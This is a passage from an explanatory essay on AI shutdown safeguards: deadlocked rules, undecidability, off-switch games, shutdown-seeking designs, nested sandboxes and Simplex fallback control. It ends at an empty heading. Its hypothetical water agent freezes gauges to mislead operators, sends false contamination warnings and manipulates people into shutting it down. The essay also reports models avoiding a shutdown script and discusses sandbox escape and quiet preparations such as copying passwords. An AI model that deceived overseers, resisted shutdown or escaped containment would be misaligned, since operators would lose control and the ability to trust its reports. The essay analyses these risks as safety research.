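The tank rule requires at least 4,000, so the agent can satisfy all three rules as long as D is no more than 9,500. Ordinary daytime demand is 7,000. In a heatwave demand rises to 10,000, and even with maximum pumping the tanks would end the day at 35%. To meet the tank rule, the agent would have to pump an extra 500 cubic metres, which breaks the pumping rule, or withhold 500 from customers, which breaks the supply rule.

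What happens next depends on how the surrounding software is written. The table is based on 12-hour days and nights, steady demand, and an ordinary day after the hot one.

| What the software does | What happens to the water |
|---|---|
| Stops, with the pumps off | The tanks run dry about ten hours after dawn |
| Holds its last command, the night's pumping rate | The agent breaks the pumping rule, and the tanks overflow on the second night unless someone steps in |
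| Relaxes a rule | The tanks, the customers or the wells lose out, depending on which rule the programmer ranked lowest |
| Crashes and restarts | The program meets the same conflict after every restart, and nobody can predict what the pumps do in between |

Of the possible responses, only stopping is the intended halt, and it leaves the region without water by late afternoon. Engineers often relax the rules deliberately by attaching a penalty to breaking each one, and the program then breaks whichever rule carries the smallest penalty. This is sensible engineering, but it removes the deadlock that was supposed to halt the system.

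Rules given to a language model as instructions in its prompt may not cause a deadlock. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, so it can always output something, however badly its instructions conflict. A deadlock requires a separate program that checks each action against the rules and blocks those that fail.

More seriously, the deadlock responds to the wrong event. It stops the agent in a heatwave, when the agent has done nothing wrong, but the plan to freeze the gauges does not trigger it. On the first day of that plan, operators in the control room see tanks at 85%, customers with all the water they want, and no daytime pumping, so all three rules appear to hold.

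The company could target the halt better by writing rules that conflict whenever the agent finds a plan costing less than €136 a day, the lowest honest cost. But a single line of code that halts the agent below €136 would have the same effect. Any set of rules that conflict under certain conditions could be replaced by an explicit instruction to stop under those conditions, which can also name what should take over. A deadlock therefore needs as good a trigger as any other guardrail, and its result is less certain.

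### Why a contradiction doesn't stop a reasoner

The proposal also relies on the intuition that a contradiction halts reasoning, but in classical logic a contradiction lets a reasoner prove anything. On the day of the heatwave, the proof could go like this.

1. The pumping rule implies that today's plan respects the pumping limit.
2. It follows that either today's plan respects the pumping limit or the agent may freeze the gauges. An "either/or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is true.
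3. The tank rule and the supply rule, together with the demand forecast, imply that today's plan does not respect the pumping limit.
4. That eliminates the first part of the "either/or" statement, so the agent may freeze the gauges.

The argument does not depend on gauges, so the same steps would prove that the agent may do anything else. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

Whether contradictory rules stop an agent depends on what the agent has to prove. An agent that needs proof that an action is permitted will find one for every action, so the rules won't stop it. An agent that must avoid every action it can prove forbidden will do nothing, because it can prove that all of them are. A designer who wants a halt would need the second kind of agent, and a small change to the code could turn it into the first. The same problem affects a program that checks other systems. Gumbau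 Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that a verifier based on inconsistent rules issues false certificates of safety.

Some non-classical logics prevent a contradiction from implying every statement, but a reasoner that uses one does not halt either. Many practical planners do not use this kind of proof. They pass the rules to a solver, which reports that no solution exists, and the surrounding software must then choose one of the responses in the table.

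### The robot that dithered

The closest thing to a physical test comes from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot with a simulation of itself and its surroundings. Twice a second, the robot could simulate about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds ahead, and estimate the danger to itself and others. If some moves were safer for a person than others, it favoured the safest for that person, even at some risk to itself.

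The hazard was a virtual hole in the floor. A second robot, which could not sense the hole, played the person and drove straight towards it. In every run, the rescuer saved the second robot by moving into its path, which triggered its collision avoidance and turned it away.

The researchers then added a third robot to represent a second person, the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one of the two in about 58% and both in 9%. Winfield's blog post of the same name (2014) reports that it saved only one in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14.

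Winfield writes that in the failed runs the rescuer clearly had time to save one of the two. It would start towards one, detect the danger to the other almost immediately, and keep changing course until it was too late to save either. Its controller kept no record of its previous choice, so it could reverse its decision every half second. The team had deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it, and because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma.

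The robot's rules always permitted some move, so this was not a strict logical deadlock, but it shows how an evenly balanced conflict can affect a physical machine. The robot kept moving, much like Speedy, and when the balance held, both "people" fell into the hole. In 19 of the 33 runs the conflict resolved itself, because the robots never started from exactly the same place at exactly the same moment. A guardrail that depends on a precise balance would be similarly fragile.

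Explicit priorities can prevent dithering, but who gets help then depends on small details. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the robot's decision procedure as a set of ranked rules and simulated it on a five-by-five grid. Using a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system, they confirmed that whenever the robot believed a person was in danger and had a safe path to them, that person did not fall.

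Even so, one person never fell and the other sometimes did, because the hole lay between the robot and the second person. Dennis and colleagues traced this to the robot's opening move, in which it always picked the same far corner from several equally good squares. A random choice would have changed the outcome. Asimov eventually gave his fictional robots a similar remedy. In a passage from *The Robots of Dawn* that a reader quoted to Winfield, modern robots choose at random between equal harms and then stick to the choice.

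### What no program can check

A designer would like to know in advance whether a system will halt where it should and nowhere else. A short calculation can determine this for three simple rules about water, but no method can do so for every program.

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem, and mathematicians call such questions undecidable. Rice's theorem extends the result to every yes-or-no question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. "Does this program ever give a harmful output?" is one of these questions. (Questions about the text of a program, such as its length, are not.)

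*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why no verifier can correctly tell, for every AI program, whether it is aligned. Suppose such a verifier existed. An opponent could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, then gives a misaligned output if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned". The verifier would be wrong in both cases.

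*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of reasoning to harm. A program written to run another program to the end and then hurt people does harm only if the other program finishes. A perfect detector of harm would therefore also solve the halting problem.

These results are about a single test that works for every possible program. They don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, which is why Melo and colleagues think progress is still possible.

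### Systems built to halt

One proposal is to build new systems from parts already proved to have the desired property, joined by operations that preserve it, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems. For example, an ordinary neural network with finitely many layers always halts, because each layer performs a fixed number of calculations.

In principle, someone could then check such a network's output for every possible input, but an input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so this is feasible only for very small inputs. An option that needs less computation is to add a judge, a program that examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with an output approved in advance. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and writing a judge that fully captures what people want is as hard as writing a perfect proxy.

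Loops remove the guarantee that a system will halt. A language model generates text until it produces an end marker, which it may never do, so deployed systems also cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop outside that one. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole system, which would force it into one of a small number of final states. They mention about 32 (2^5), which is few enough for specialists to examine each one.

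Their example of a tractable limit, 2^80 steps, is less practical. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to reach it, so a working limit would have to be far lower.

They also suggest a softer version, in which the cost of running rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward:

value = reward − α × exp(β × time)

If the largest possible reward is 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per hour, the penalty exceeds every reward after about 46 hours. Melo and colleagues compare a system without such a limit to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. Unlike a counter, which can force a system to stop, a rising penalty only gives it a reason to stop. The penalty has no effect if training has produced a system that pursues something other than the specified reward, and it also encourages the system to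 rush before the deadline.

Even a perfect counter guarantees only that the program ends. Suppose the water agent starts work at dusk, sends one command every 15 minutes and shuts down after 96 commands, a full day later. It can freeze the gauge readings at dawn with just one of them. The agent then halts on schedule, with the tanks at 15% and the control room display still showing 85%. The counter also covers only the agent's own steps, so a script that the agent has scheduled on another computer keeps running.

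Melo and colleagues say that halting makes a system's alignment decidable, so that people can at least investigate it, but they accept that halting does not make the system aligned. They also acknowledge that their filtering method could equally produce a provably misaligned system.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that even this offers little. Exhaustive search can settle the question for a single finite system, but the search may be impossibly long. Chess, for example, has about 10^44 positions, too many for anyone to examine. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 also implies that no algorithm can always decide whether a property holds in every finite system.

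That second limit matters if a system can rewrite itself into almost any other system. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no general algorithm can tell whether a safety property that holds today will survive the system's next change to itself, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. This conclusion goes further than the proof, which only rules out a single test for all systems. A particular system could still be restricted to changes that people have proved safe, in keeping with Melo and colleagues' approach. Gumbau Mezquita would count that restriction as a loss of generality, so the disagreement is mainly about whether such a system would be capable enough to be worth building.

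### Ways a deadlock can fail

Doing nothing can hurt people. Winfield and colleagues illustrated their robot's choices by giving standing still a danger score of 0 for the robot and 10, the worst possible, for the person walking towards the hole. A low-speed collision scored 4 for each. A designer could reasonably limit deadlocks to tasks where inaction is harmless, such as drafting reports or proposing new drug molecules. That limit would exclude water networks, aircraft and hospital ventilators unless something else takes over after the stop.

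An outsider who knows the rules can also cause the conflict. On a hot day with demand at 9,400 cubic metres, someone who opened enough fire hydrants to draw another 150 could shut down the region's pumps. Landmines carry a similar risk. Turchin warns that hackers could use plain text to influence any future AI, and asks benevolent AIs not to read his list. Keeping the rules secret would help a little, but would also stop independent experts from checking them. A better precaution is to make the conflict depend on things that outsiders can't easily change, such as the agent's own commands.

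A system that can edit its own rules has a reason to repair them, since a halt lowers its score. Haider, drawing on work by Nate Soares and colleagues, notes that a system able to change its code might give less weight to human instructions or create sub-agents that bypass a shutdown command. The obvious remedy is to keep the rules in a separate checker that the system cannot alter. This is good practice, but it reintroduces a separate component that could be attacked, and avoiding one was among the proposal's main attractions.

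An unanswerable rule could be most useful for controlling self-modification. Suppose a system may change its own code only after proving that the new version is safe. Haider explains that, by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, which makes it hard for a system to prove that a more powerful successor is safe. The rule would therefore block many changes, including many harmless improvements, while the existing version carried on with its ordinary work. It would still need an enforcer outside the system.

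Finally, a system may settle the conflict in an unforeseen way. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL has to be truthful with its crew while hiding the purpose of their mission from them, and it ends up killing them. During the heatwave, the water agent could falsely warn customers that the water is contaminated. Demand would drop below 9,500 cubic metres, and the agent would satisfy all three rules without withholding any water.

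A rule against false warnings would block that option but leave others open. It is safer for the company to resolve conflicts between its rules before switching the system on, so that the agent has none to settle. The company can use a solver to find the conditions under which the rules clash. Deciding what should happen in each case, such as banning garden watering during a heatwave, then removes the deadlock from those rules.

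## Making shutdown the easiest goal to reach

Alarms, step counters and contradictory rules do not remove a system's incentive to avoid being stopped. Designers can change that incentive in two main ways. They can make the system unsure of its goal, so that it treats a person's decision to stop it as useful information. Or they can make shutdown the system's first goal and useful work its second choice, and keep the off switch out of its reach until it becomes capable enough to worry them.

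### Deferring to people out of uncertainty

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference as a game between a robot and a person. The robot can carry out a plan without giving the person a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure how good or bad the plan would be for them.

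*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the hotel and says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no, and the outcome is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob does better by leaving the decision to Alice.

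Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides rationally, waiting is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about the plan. A switch that lightning might trip at random carries none, so the robot gains nothing by leaving it connected.

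The incentive also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident about what the plan is worth. A robot that is certain has a reason to wait only if the person never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

Neth shows how little human error is needed. Suppose Rob is fairly confident about the hotel and puts its value between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But Rob may mishear Alice, or she may misstate what she wants. If that happens with probability ε, asking is worth

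40.5 − 41ε,

which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Rob then books without asking. In the earlier case, where the value ran from −40 to 60, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, and asking stays ahead until the error rate reaches about 31%. A less certain robot tolerates far more human error, but a robot that learns from experience becomes more certain.

This undermines the original reason for using uncertainty, which was that nobody can write down the right goal. If deference depends on exactly how uncertain the robot is, designers have to write down the right starting beliefs instead, and Neth sees no reason to think that is easier. He adds that some reasonable decision rules, such as those that give extra weight to the worst case, can lead an agent to avoid information.

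Even when the human has perfect judgement, an assistant may have reason to act without asking if the two have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows whether their operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which kind the code suits. On an old system, suitable code has a payoff of 3, while modern code crashes the computer and has a payoff of −5. A user with an old system who had to approve every program would always refuse, since the average payoff is −1. The assistant therefore does better to run old-style code without asking. Clark points to another gap, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had flagged themselves. If a robot can learn what people want from another source, it may disable the switch first and then find out what they want before deciding what to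 do.

Thorstad (2026) is more hopeful about deference in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He compares an AI agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found but drops it when told to. He argues that an urgent request to shut down is strong evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent with any regard for human preferences should respond to it. This is a fair reply for urgent warnings, which people seldom give by mistake. It helps less in Neth's case, where the robot acts before anyone can object.

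### Why indifference is hard to build

Designers might prefer a system that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make shutting down exactly as valuable to the system as carrying on. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved that this balance is delicate for agents that meet some fairly ordinary conditions. Such an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers the alternative.

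Thornley's own remedy is to give the agent no preference between longer and shorter runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. Thorstad objects that such an agent can pass up coins it could have collected. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The trained agent chooses at random between the short and long games, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

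Shutdown-seeking designs deliberately make the agent favour shutdown instead of trying to keep it neutral. They also avoid a weakness in deference that Conitzer identifies in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026). Deference works only if people can tell when a system has become dangerous and are willing to stop it, but they may prefer to keep enjoying its benefits.

### From negative rewards to a goal of shutting down

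Martin, Everitt and Hutter gave the earliest formal version in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and a simpler agent that knows its environment from the start. They defined death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions. For an agent that maximises total reward, death is equivalent to receiving zero reward for ever.

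The sign of the rewards therefore matters. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.8 a day for ten more days. Carrying on is worth 8 and death is worth 0, so it carries on. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, carrying on is worth −2 and death is still worth 0, so it chooses death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative. In standard reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change behaviour.

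They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An agent built this way would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of continuing to improve itself, and nobody would have to write or enforce a condition for triggering the tripwire. They concede that such an agent would itself be hazardous and that giving it a safe way to end itself is a significant design problem.

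They also show that because AIXI never observes its own death, it becomes more confident each time it survives a risk that the risk was not real. For the same reason, a learning agent that had tried to shut down and failed might underestimate its chances of succeeding.

Turchin's "wireheading bomb" is meant to stop a dangerous system by offering it an easy way to get maximum reward. In one version, the reward function is readable in the system's source code. A system that gains access to its code to improve itself can set its reward to the maximum, after which it should have nothing left to do. In another version, the reward function is sealed in a cryptographic box, and the operators keep a string of numbers that the box would score as perfect. They could give the string to a dangerous system as a stop code, and the system would have no reason to refuse it.

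But a system that knows or guesses that the string exists may pursue little else, and could behave badly enough to make people hand the string over. Turchin accepts that the mechanism might turn a safe AI into a dangerous "addict". The machine also keeps running after it gets maximum reward, as do any programs it has started.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI system the final goal of shutting down and placing it in an "unfriendly environment" that prevents it from doing so until it develops a dangerous capability. If the worry is hacking, the designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the worry is internet access, they could publish the shutdown procedure on a website. Meanwhile, the system can earn its shutdown by doing useful work.

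Proponents argue that shutdown is an unusually easy goal to specify, for example as computing use below some threshold, and that a system can finish with it for good. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them or making spares. Shutdown doesn't leave room for this doubt, because a system that is still thinking knows it hasn't shut down yet, and after shutting down it can't double-check anything.

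Training could still teach the wrong goal. A system rewarded for pressing a shutdown button might come to value the pressing itself, and then disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure, in which an agent comes to value steps towards its goal for their own sake. If the goal is shutdown, such an agent has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

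The best-known objection, which Soares and colleagues raised, is that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down. A water agent that wanted to shut down but could not reach the button might let the tanks run low until the operators switched it off. Goldstein and Robinson answer that designers can make misbehaviour a poor way to reach shutdown. The operators could respond to it with a slow shutdown, cutting the system's computing power until it is barely running and cannot speed up the process. The agent would then reach shutdown sooner by doing its job properly. Goldstein and Robinson also expect designers to learn from each failure and try again. Designers of a water system would be wise to do this on a simulated network.

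### Two sandboxes with a button between them

Conitzer gives the unfriendly environment a specific layout. The AI runs inside an inner sandbox, a confined computing environment, which sits inside an outer one. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits between the two walls. The designers make the outer sandbox as hard and slow to escape as they can, and the inner one just strong enough that an escape would start to concern them. The AI does its work through a restricted channel to the outside, such as text messages.

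The system's instructions make pressing a shutdown button its first priority and useful work its second. If it can get out of the inner sandbox, it presses the button and stops; otherwise, it does best by working. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens at a set pressure, with capability in place of pressure.

The inner sandbox needs a way out for each ability that would worry the designers. To detect unrestricted web access, they could set up a public web page and tell the AI that a single visit will open the sandbox or shut the AI down immediately. To detect skill at manipulating people, they could set puzzles about what people believe and want, whose solutions open the sandbox. Solving these puzzles has to be easier than manipulating a real operator. If the AI can manipulate people through the text channel but can't get out, the inner sandbox is too strong.

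The wording of the goal matters too. An AI told only to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down, and one told only to shut down might do so destructively. Conitzer suggests combining the two into one goal, to press the button and thereby shut down.

This valve responds to what a system can do, not to how badly its proxy has gone wrong. An agent stuck in the inner sandbox pursues its second goal as hard as any other agent would. The water agent would still freeze its gauges, because that takes one ordinary command and no special ability. The company could wire the shutdown button to that command, so that the agent would shut itself down on its first morning. If a simple controller then took over the pumps, the company would learn before any tank emptied that the agent could use the command.

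### Four assumptions and an informal proof

Conitzer describes an AI's capabilities as a list of scores, one for each ability, and calls one system stronger than another if it scores higher on every ability. The theorem has four assumptions about every dangerous list of scores.

- **Escape:** some lower set of scores, and every set above it, is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- **Gradual steps:** developers will at some point test a system whose scores lie between the escape level and the dangerous level, and finish testing it before they try anything stronger.
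- **Obedience:** that system will immediately get out and press the button.
- **Restraint:** the developers will then stop building stronger systems.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous system. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody did build one. By the second assumption, they had already tested a weaker system above the escape level. That system escaped and pressed the button. The developers then stopped, so they never built the dangerous one.

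Suppose, for example, that a system scoring 80 for hacking and 40 for persuasion is dangerous, and that the inner sandbox opens at 60 and 30. The developers test a system at 70 and 35, it shuts itself down, and they go no further.

The proof is short because its assumptions contain almost all of the argument. The escape assumption requires the designers to foresee every dangerous ability and to build an exit that opens before the system acquires it. Conitzer notes that designers who miss an ability might still get lucky if the system first becomes good at something they did foresee.

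The assumption of gradual steps rules out large jumps and also some uneven progress. Suppose the developers' last system scored 55 for hacking and 50 for persuasion, and their next one scores 80 and 40. The earlier system was too weak at hacking to escape, the later one is already dangerous, and the developers never tested anything in between.

Experiments can provide more evidence about obedience than about the other assumptions. Thorstad reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and kept solving problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell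 to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over every other one.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining that the way to comply was to keep asking for problems. Thorstad concludes that the study is weak evidence of dangerous resistance, since it covers one harmless task and most of the models behaved well. The study is less reassuring for Conitzer's design, because the valve needs a system that puts shutdown ahead of its task at the first opportunity, and the strongest models did the opposite until someone gave them clear instructions. Conitzer anticipates that a system trained to complete every objective might postpone shutdown until it had finished its secondary task, perhaps by making major changes in the world.

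Training could shift these preferences, but a shift would be hard to interpret. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) examines whether changing a small model's internal activity can move its answers from "keep" to "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper cautions that the original "keep" answers do not show that the model has a motive to preserve itself. By the same reasoning, "stop" answers would not show that it wants to shut down.

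### Acting now or preparing first

A system whose goal is to shut down may still delay if its first attempt might fail. It could spend the time improving its chances, and those preparations might be harmful. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that tries to disempower people before its first attempt because they might block a second.

Suppose that the system has a single attempt. It succeeds with probability 0.90 now, or 0.99 after t steps of preparation. Suppose also that the system discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 per step, so that shutting down t steps from now is worth 0.99^t as much as shutting down immediately. Waiting pays if

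0.99 × 0.99^t > 0.90.

The left side is about 0.904 at nine steps and about 0.895 at ten, so waiting is better whenever t is 9 or less. The result is sensitive to the discount.

| Discount factor per step | Longest preparation worth making |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | None |
| 0.99 | 9 steps |
| 0.999 | 95 steps |
| 1 (no discount) | Any length |

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley sets out his theorems and reaches a similar conclusion in general terms: the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate its shutdown button.

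A steep discount is therefore one remedy, but at 0.90 per step, a reward 100 steps away is worth almost nothing. The system would then be useless for long tasks unless the designers applied that discount only to shutdown. A step may also be as short as one command, in which case nine steps are more than enough to freeze the gauges.

There are two cheaper remedies. The designers can make the button more reliable. Success one step later is worth at most 0.99, even if it is certain, so a button that works at least 99% of the time leaves nothing to gain by waiting. They can also let the system try again. If it can repeat a failed attempt at every step, with the same 0.90 chance each time, starting immediately is worth

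0.90 ÷ (1 − 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.999,

which beats any delay. Conitzer's fast, simple button is a sensible choice for this reason, although the calculation covers only the press itself. If getting out of the inner sandbox is slow or uncertain, the system may prepare for that instead.

Goldstein and Robinson respond to their own example by arguing that an attempt to disempower people would probably provoke resistance, so the AI would do better simply to try the button. People who noticed the attempt could also let it shut down. This argument is persuasive for preparations that people would notice, but quiet ones, such as copying a password for later, carry little risk of resistance.

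### Reward as a cage

*Wireheading as containment*, an informal proposal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, also proposes using reward to stop a system. It first claims that any sufficiently capable and reflective optimiser will notice that a simulation inside its own hardware delivers reward faster and more reliably than the outside world. The optimiser would choose the simulation through its own reasoning, so there would be no designed trap for it to detect and avoid.

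The second claim concerns temporal decoupling, the post's term for a state in which the system collapses all future value into the present and loses any sense of before and after. Such a system could not plan or protect itself, since both require thinking about a later time. By the post's test, a system that stops responding to sequences of inputs has become harmless, because faking the silence would require the sequential thinking it has lost.

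The author admits that nobody knows how to produce this state on existing computers, which have a clock and no experience of time. Corrupting the clock would crash the machine, and making the system care less about the future would still leave it running in sequence. The remaining option is a loop of very high reward, which the post calls a "reward seizure", but the author concedes that a system in such a loop has every reason to protect itself. *What is wireheading* also warns that a powerful AI could act to keep people from interrupting it.

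A short calculation shows how strong that reason could be. Suppose the loop gives a reward of 1 per step and the system discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. With no risk of interruption, the loop is worth 100. With a 1% risk at each step that someone will switch the system off, it is worth about 50, so the system would give up almost half of the loop's risk-free value to remove that risk.

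The other claims are doubtful too. A system whose goal concerns real water in real tanks gains nothing from a simulated network, so not every system would be drawn to one. The "delusion box" thought experiment tests this difference between real and simulated outcomes. The proposed test also fails, because an observer sees only silence, and a system that is planning something can stay silent too.

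*Reward Fuse*, another informal proposal, avoids the endless loop. Once a verified alarm detects that the system has gone wrong, the reward function changes so that shutting down earns the most reward. The post explicitly leaves aside how to detect the problem and how to protect the alarm. Those are the harder parts, because a system that expects the change while still pursuing its original reward has a reason to prevent the alarm from going off.

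*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving an AI whatever it wants that takes few resources to provide. The main drawback is that an AI with other, more dangerous aims can then concentrate on those. A desire for shutdown is the only one of these preferences without this drawback, provided the system really stops.

### Operators who keep moving the button

If the valve works, the AI switches itself off and stops doing its job, so its operators will want to turn it back on. They could first study how it got out and decide whether that ability is dangerous. Or they could strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on, which Conitzer says would make the original safeguard pointless.

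Suppose the inner sandbox can contain systems up to capability level 50 and the outer one can contain them up to level 90. After each shutdown, the operators raise the inner limit by 10. After four rounds the two limits are equal, and a system that can reach the shutdown button can also reach the outside world. Each increase looks small and follows a shutdown in which nobody got hurt. Competition makes this worse, since a company that stops after a shutdown may fall behind one that doesn't.

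Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. A running system has the same reason to resist changes that make the shutdown button harder to reach, so operators should make those changes only while the system is off.

Conitzer also worries that an AI might work for years before finding a way to shut itself down, and then do so when people can't manage without it. Going back to an earlier model might not help, because if the AI learned the method from a widely publicised discovery, earlier models could use it too. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that a system either solves immediately or never solves. This would also limit wasted effort, because a system that fails at first would do best to give up and return to its work.

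### Do safeguards that only delay failure make it worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures of this kind may increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so she would probably die instead of breaking a few bones. The AI version of this argument has four premises.

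1. A serious safety failure will happen sooner or later. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not add the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask opponents which premise they reject. They exempt measures such as aircraft maintenance checklists, which don't obviously lead to more dangerous aircraft.

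An optimist rejects the first premise. If the chance of failure is 10% this year and halves every year after that, the chance of ever failing is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability, and that near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve as the potential for damage grows. If the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level, failure is eventually certain. But at a constant 1% a year, the chance of failure would take about 69 years to reach 50%, and the argument assigns no value to those years. Cappelen and colleagues consider it too speculative to weigh the benefits of AI against a final catastrophe. That justifies caution in estimating the benefits, but not counting them as zero.

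Another reply is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This answer doesn't fit a shutdown valve very well, because when the valve trips, the developers learn that their system has become dangerously capable without suffering a failure. The valve is closer to a short rope than to chalk. Cappelen and colleagues also allow that some measures that both prevent and soften a fall, such as handles fixed to the rock, could be a good idea even if the climber gets higher.

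Whether the valve works as a rope or as chalk depends on Conitzer's assumption of restraint. Suppose that without a valve the first failure does 60 units of damage. With a valve, there is a probability q that the developers stop for good when it trips, and no failure follows. Otherwise they strengthen the inner sandbox, continue, and suffer a failure that does 90 units of damage. The valve reduces the expected damage if

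90 × (1 − q) < 60,

which means that q must be more than one in three. If the later failure would do 600 units of damage instead of 90, q must be more than nine in ten. Developers who mean to install a valve should therefore decide beforehand what they will do when it trips, and give the power to restart the system to someone who does not profit from restarting it.

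## Reverting to a safer state

Water networks, power grids and hospital ventilators have to keep running when someone switches off the AI agent controlling them, so something else must take over. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies advise operators of industrial systems to ensure that any process involving AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. Their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), also recommends setting thresholds for handing control back. Control engineers have a well-developed method for setting such thresholds.

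### A simple controller behind a capable one

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). One is a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, which does the ordinary work. The other is a simple, verified controller that can do the same job less well. A verified switch hands control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it.

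Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with a fast, unverified program that sorts lists. The system lets the program rearrange items but not add, change or delete them, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

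Nobody can check a command to a pump or an aircraft in quite this way, because the right command is often unknown. Simplex checks only whether the command would leave the system in a state the simple controller can handle. Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's limits while the normal controller is flying it.

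The capable controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a tight turn in 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

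This design is attractive for AI because the safety argument does not depend on how the capable controller works or on its objective. A developer could in principle retrain the model without redoing the argument, although *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that one widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for doing so. The capable controller must also be unable to corrupt the simple controller or the switch. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault that crashes either the simple controller or the switch removes the guarantee. One remedy is to run both on a separate processor.

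### The region from which recovery is possible

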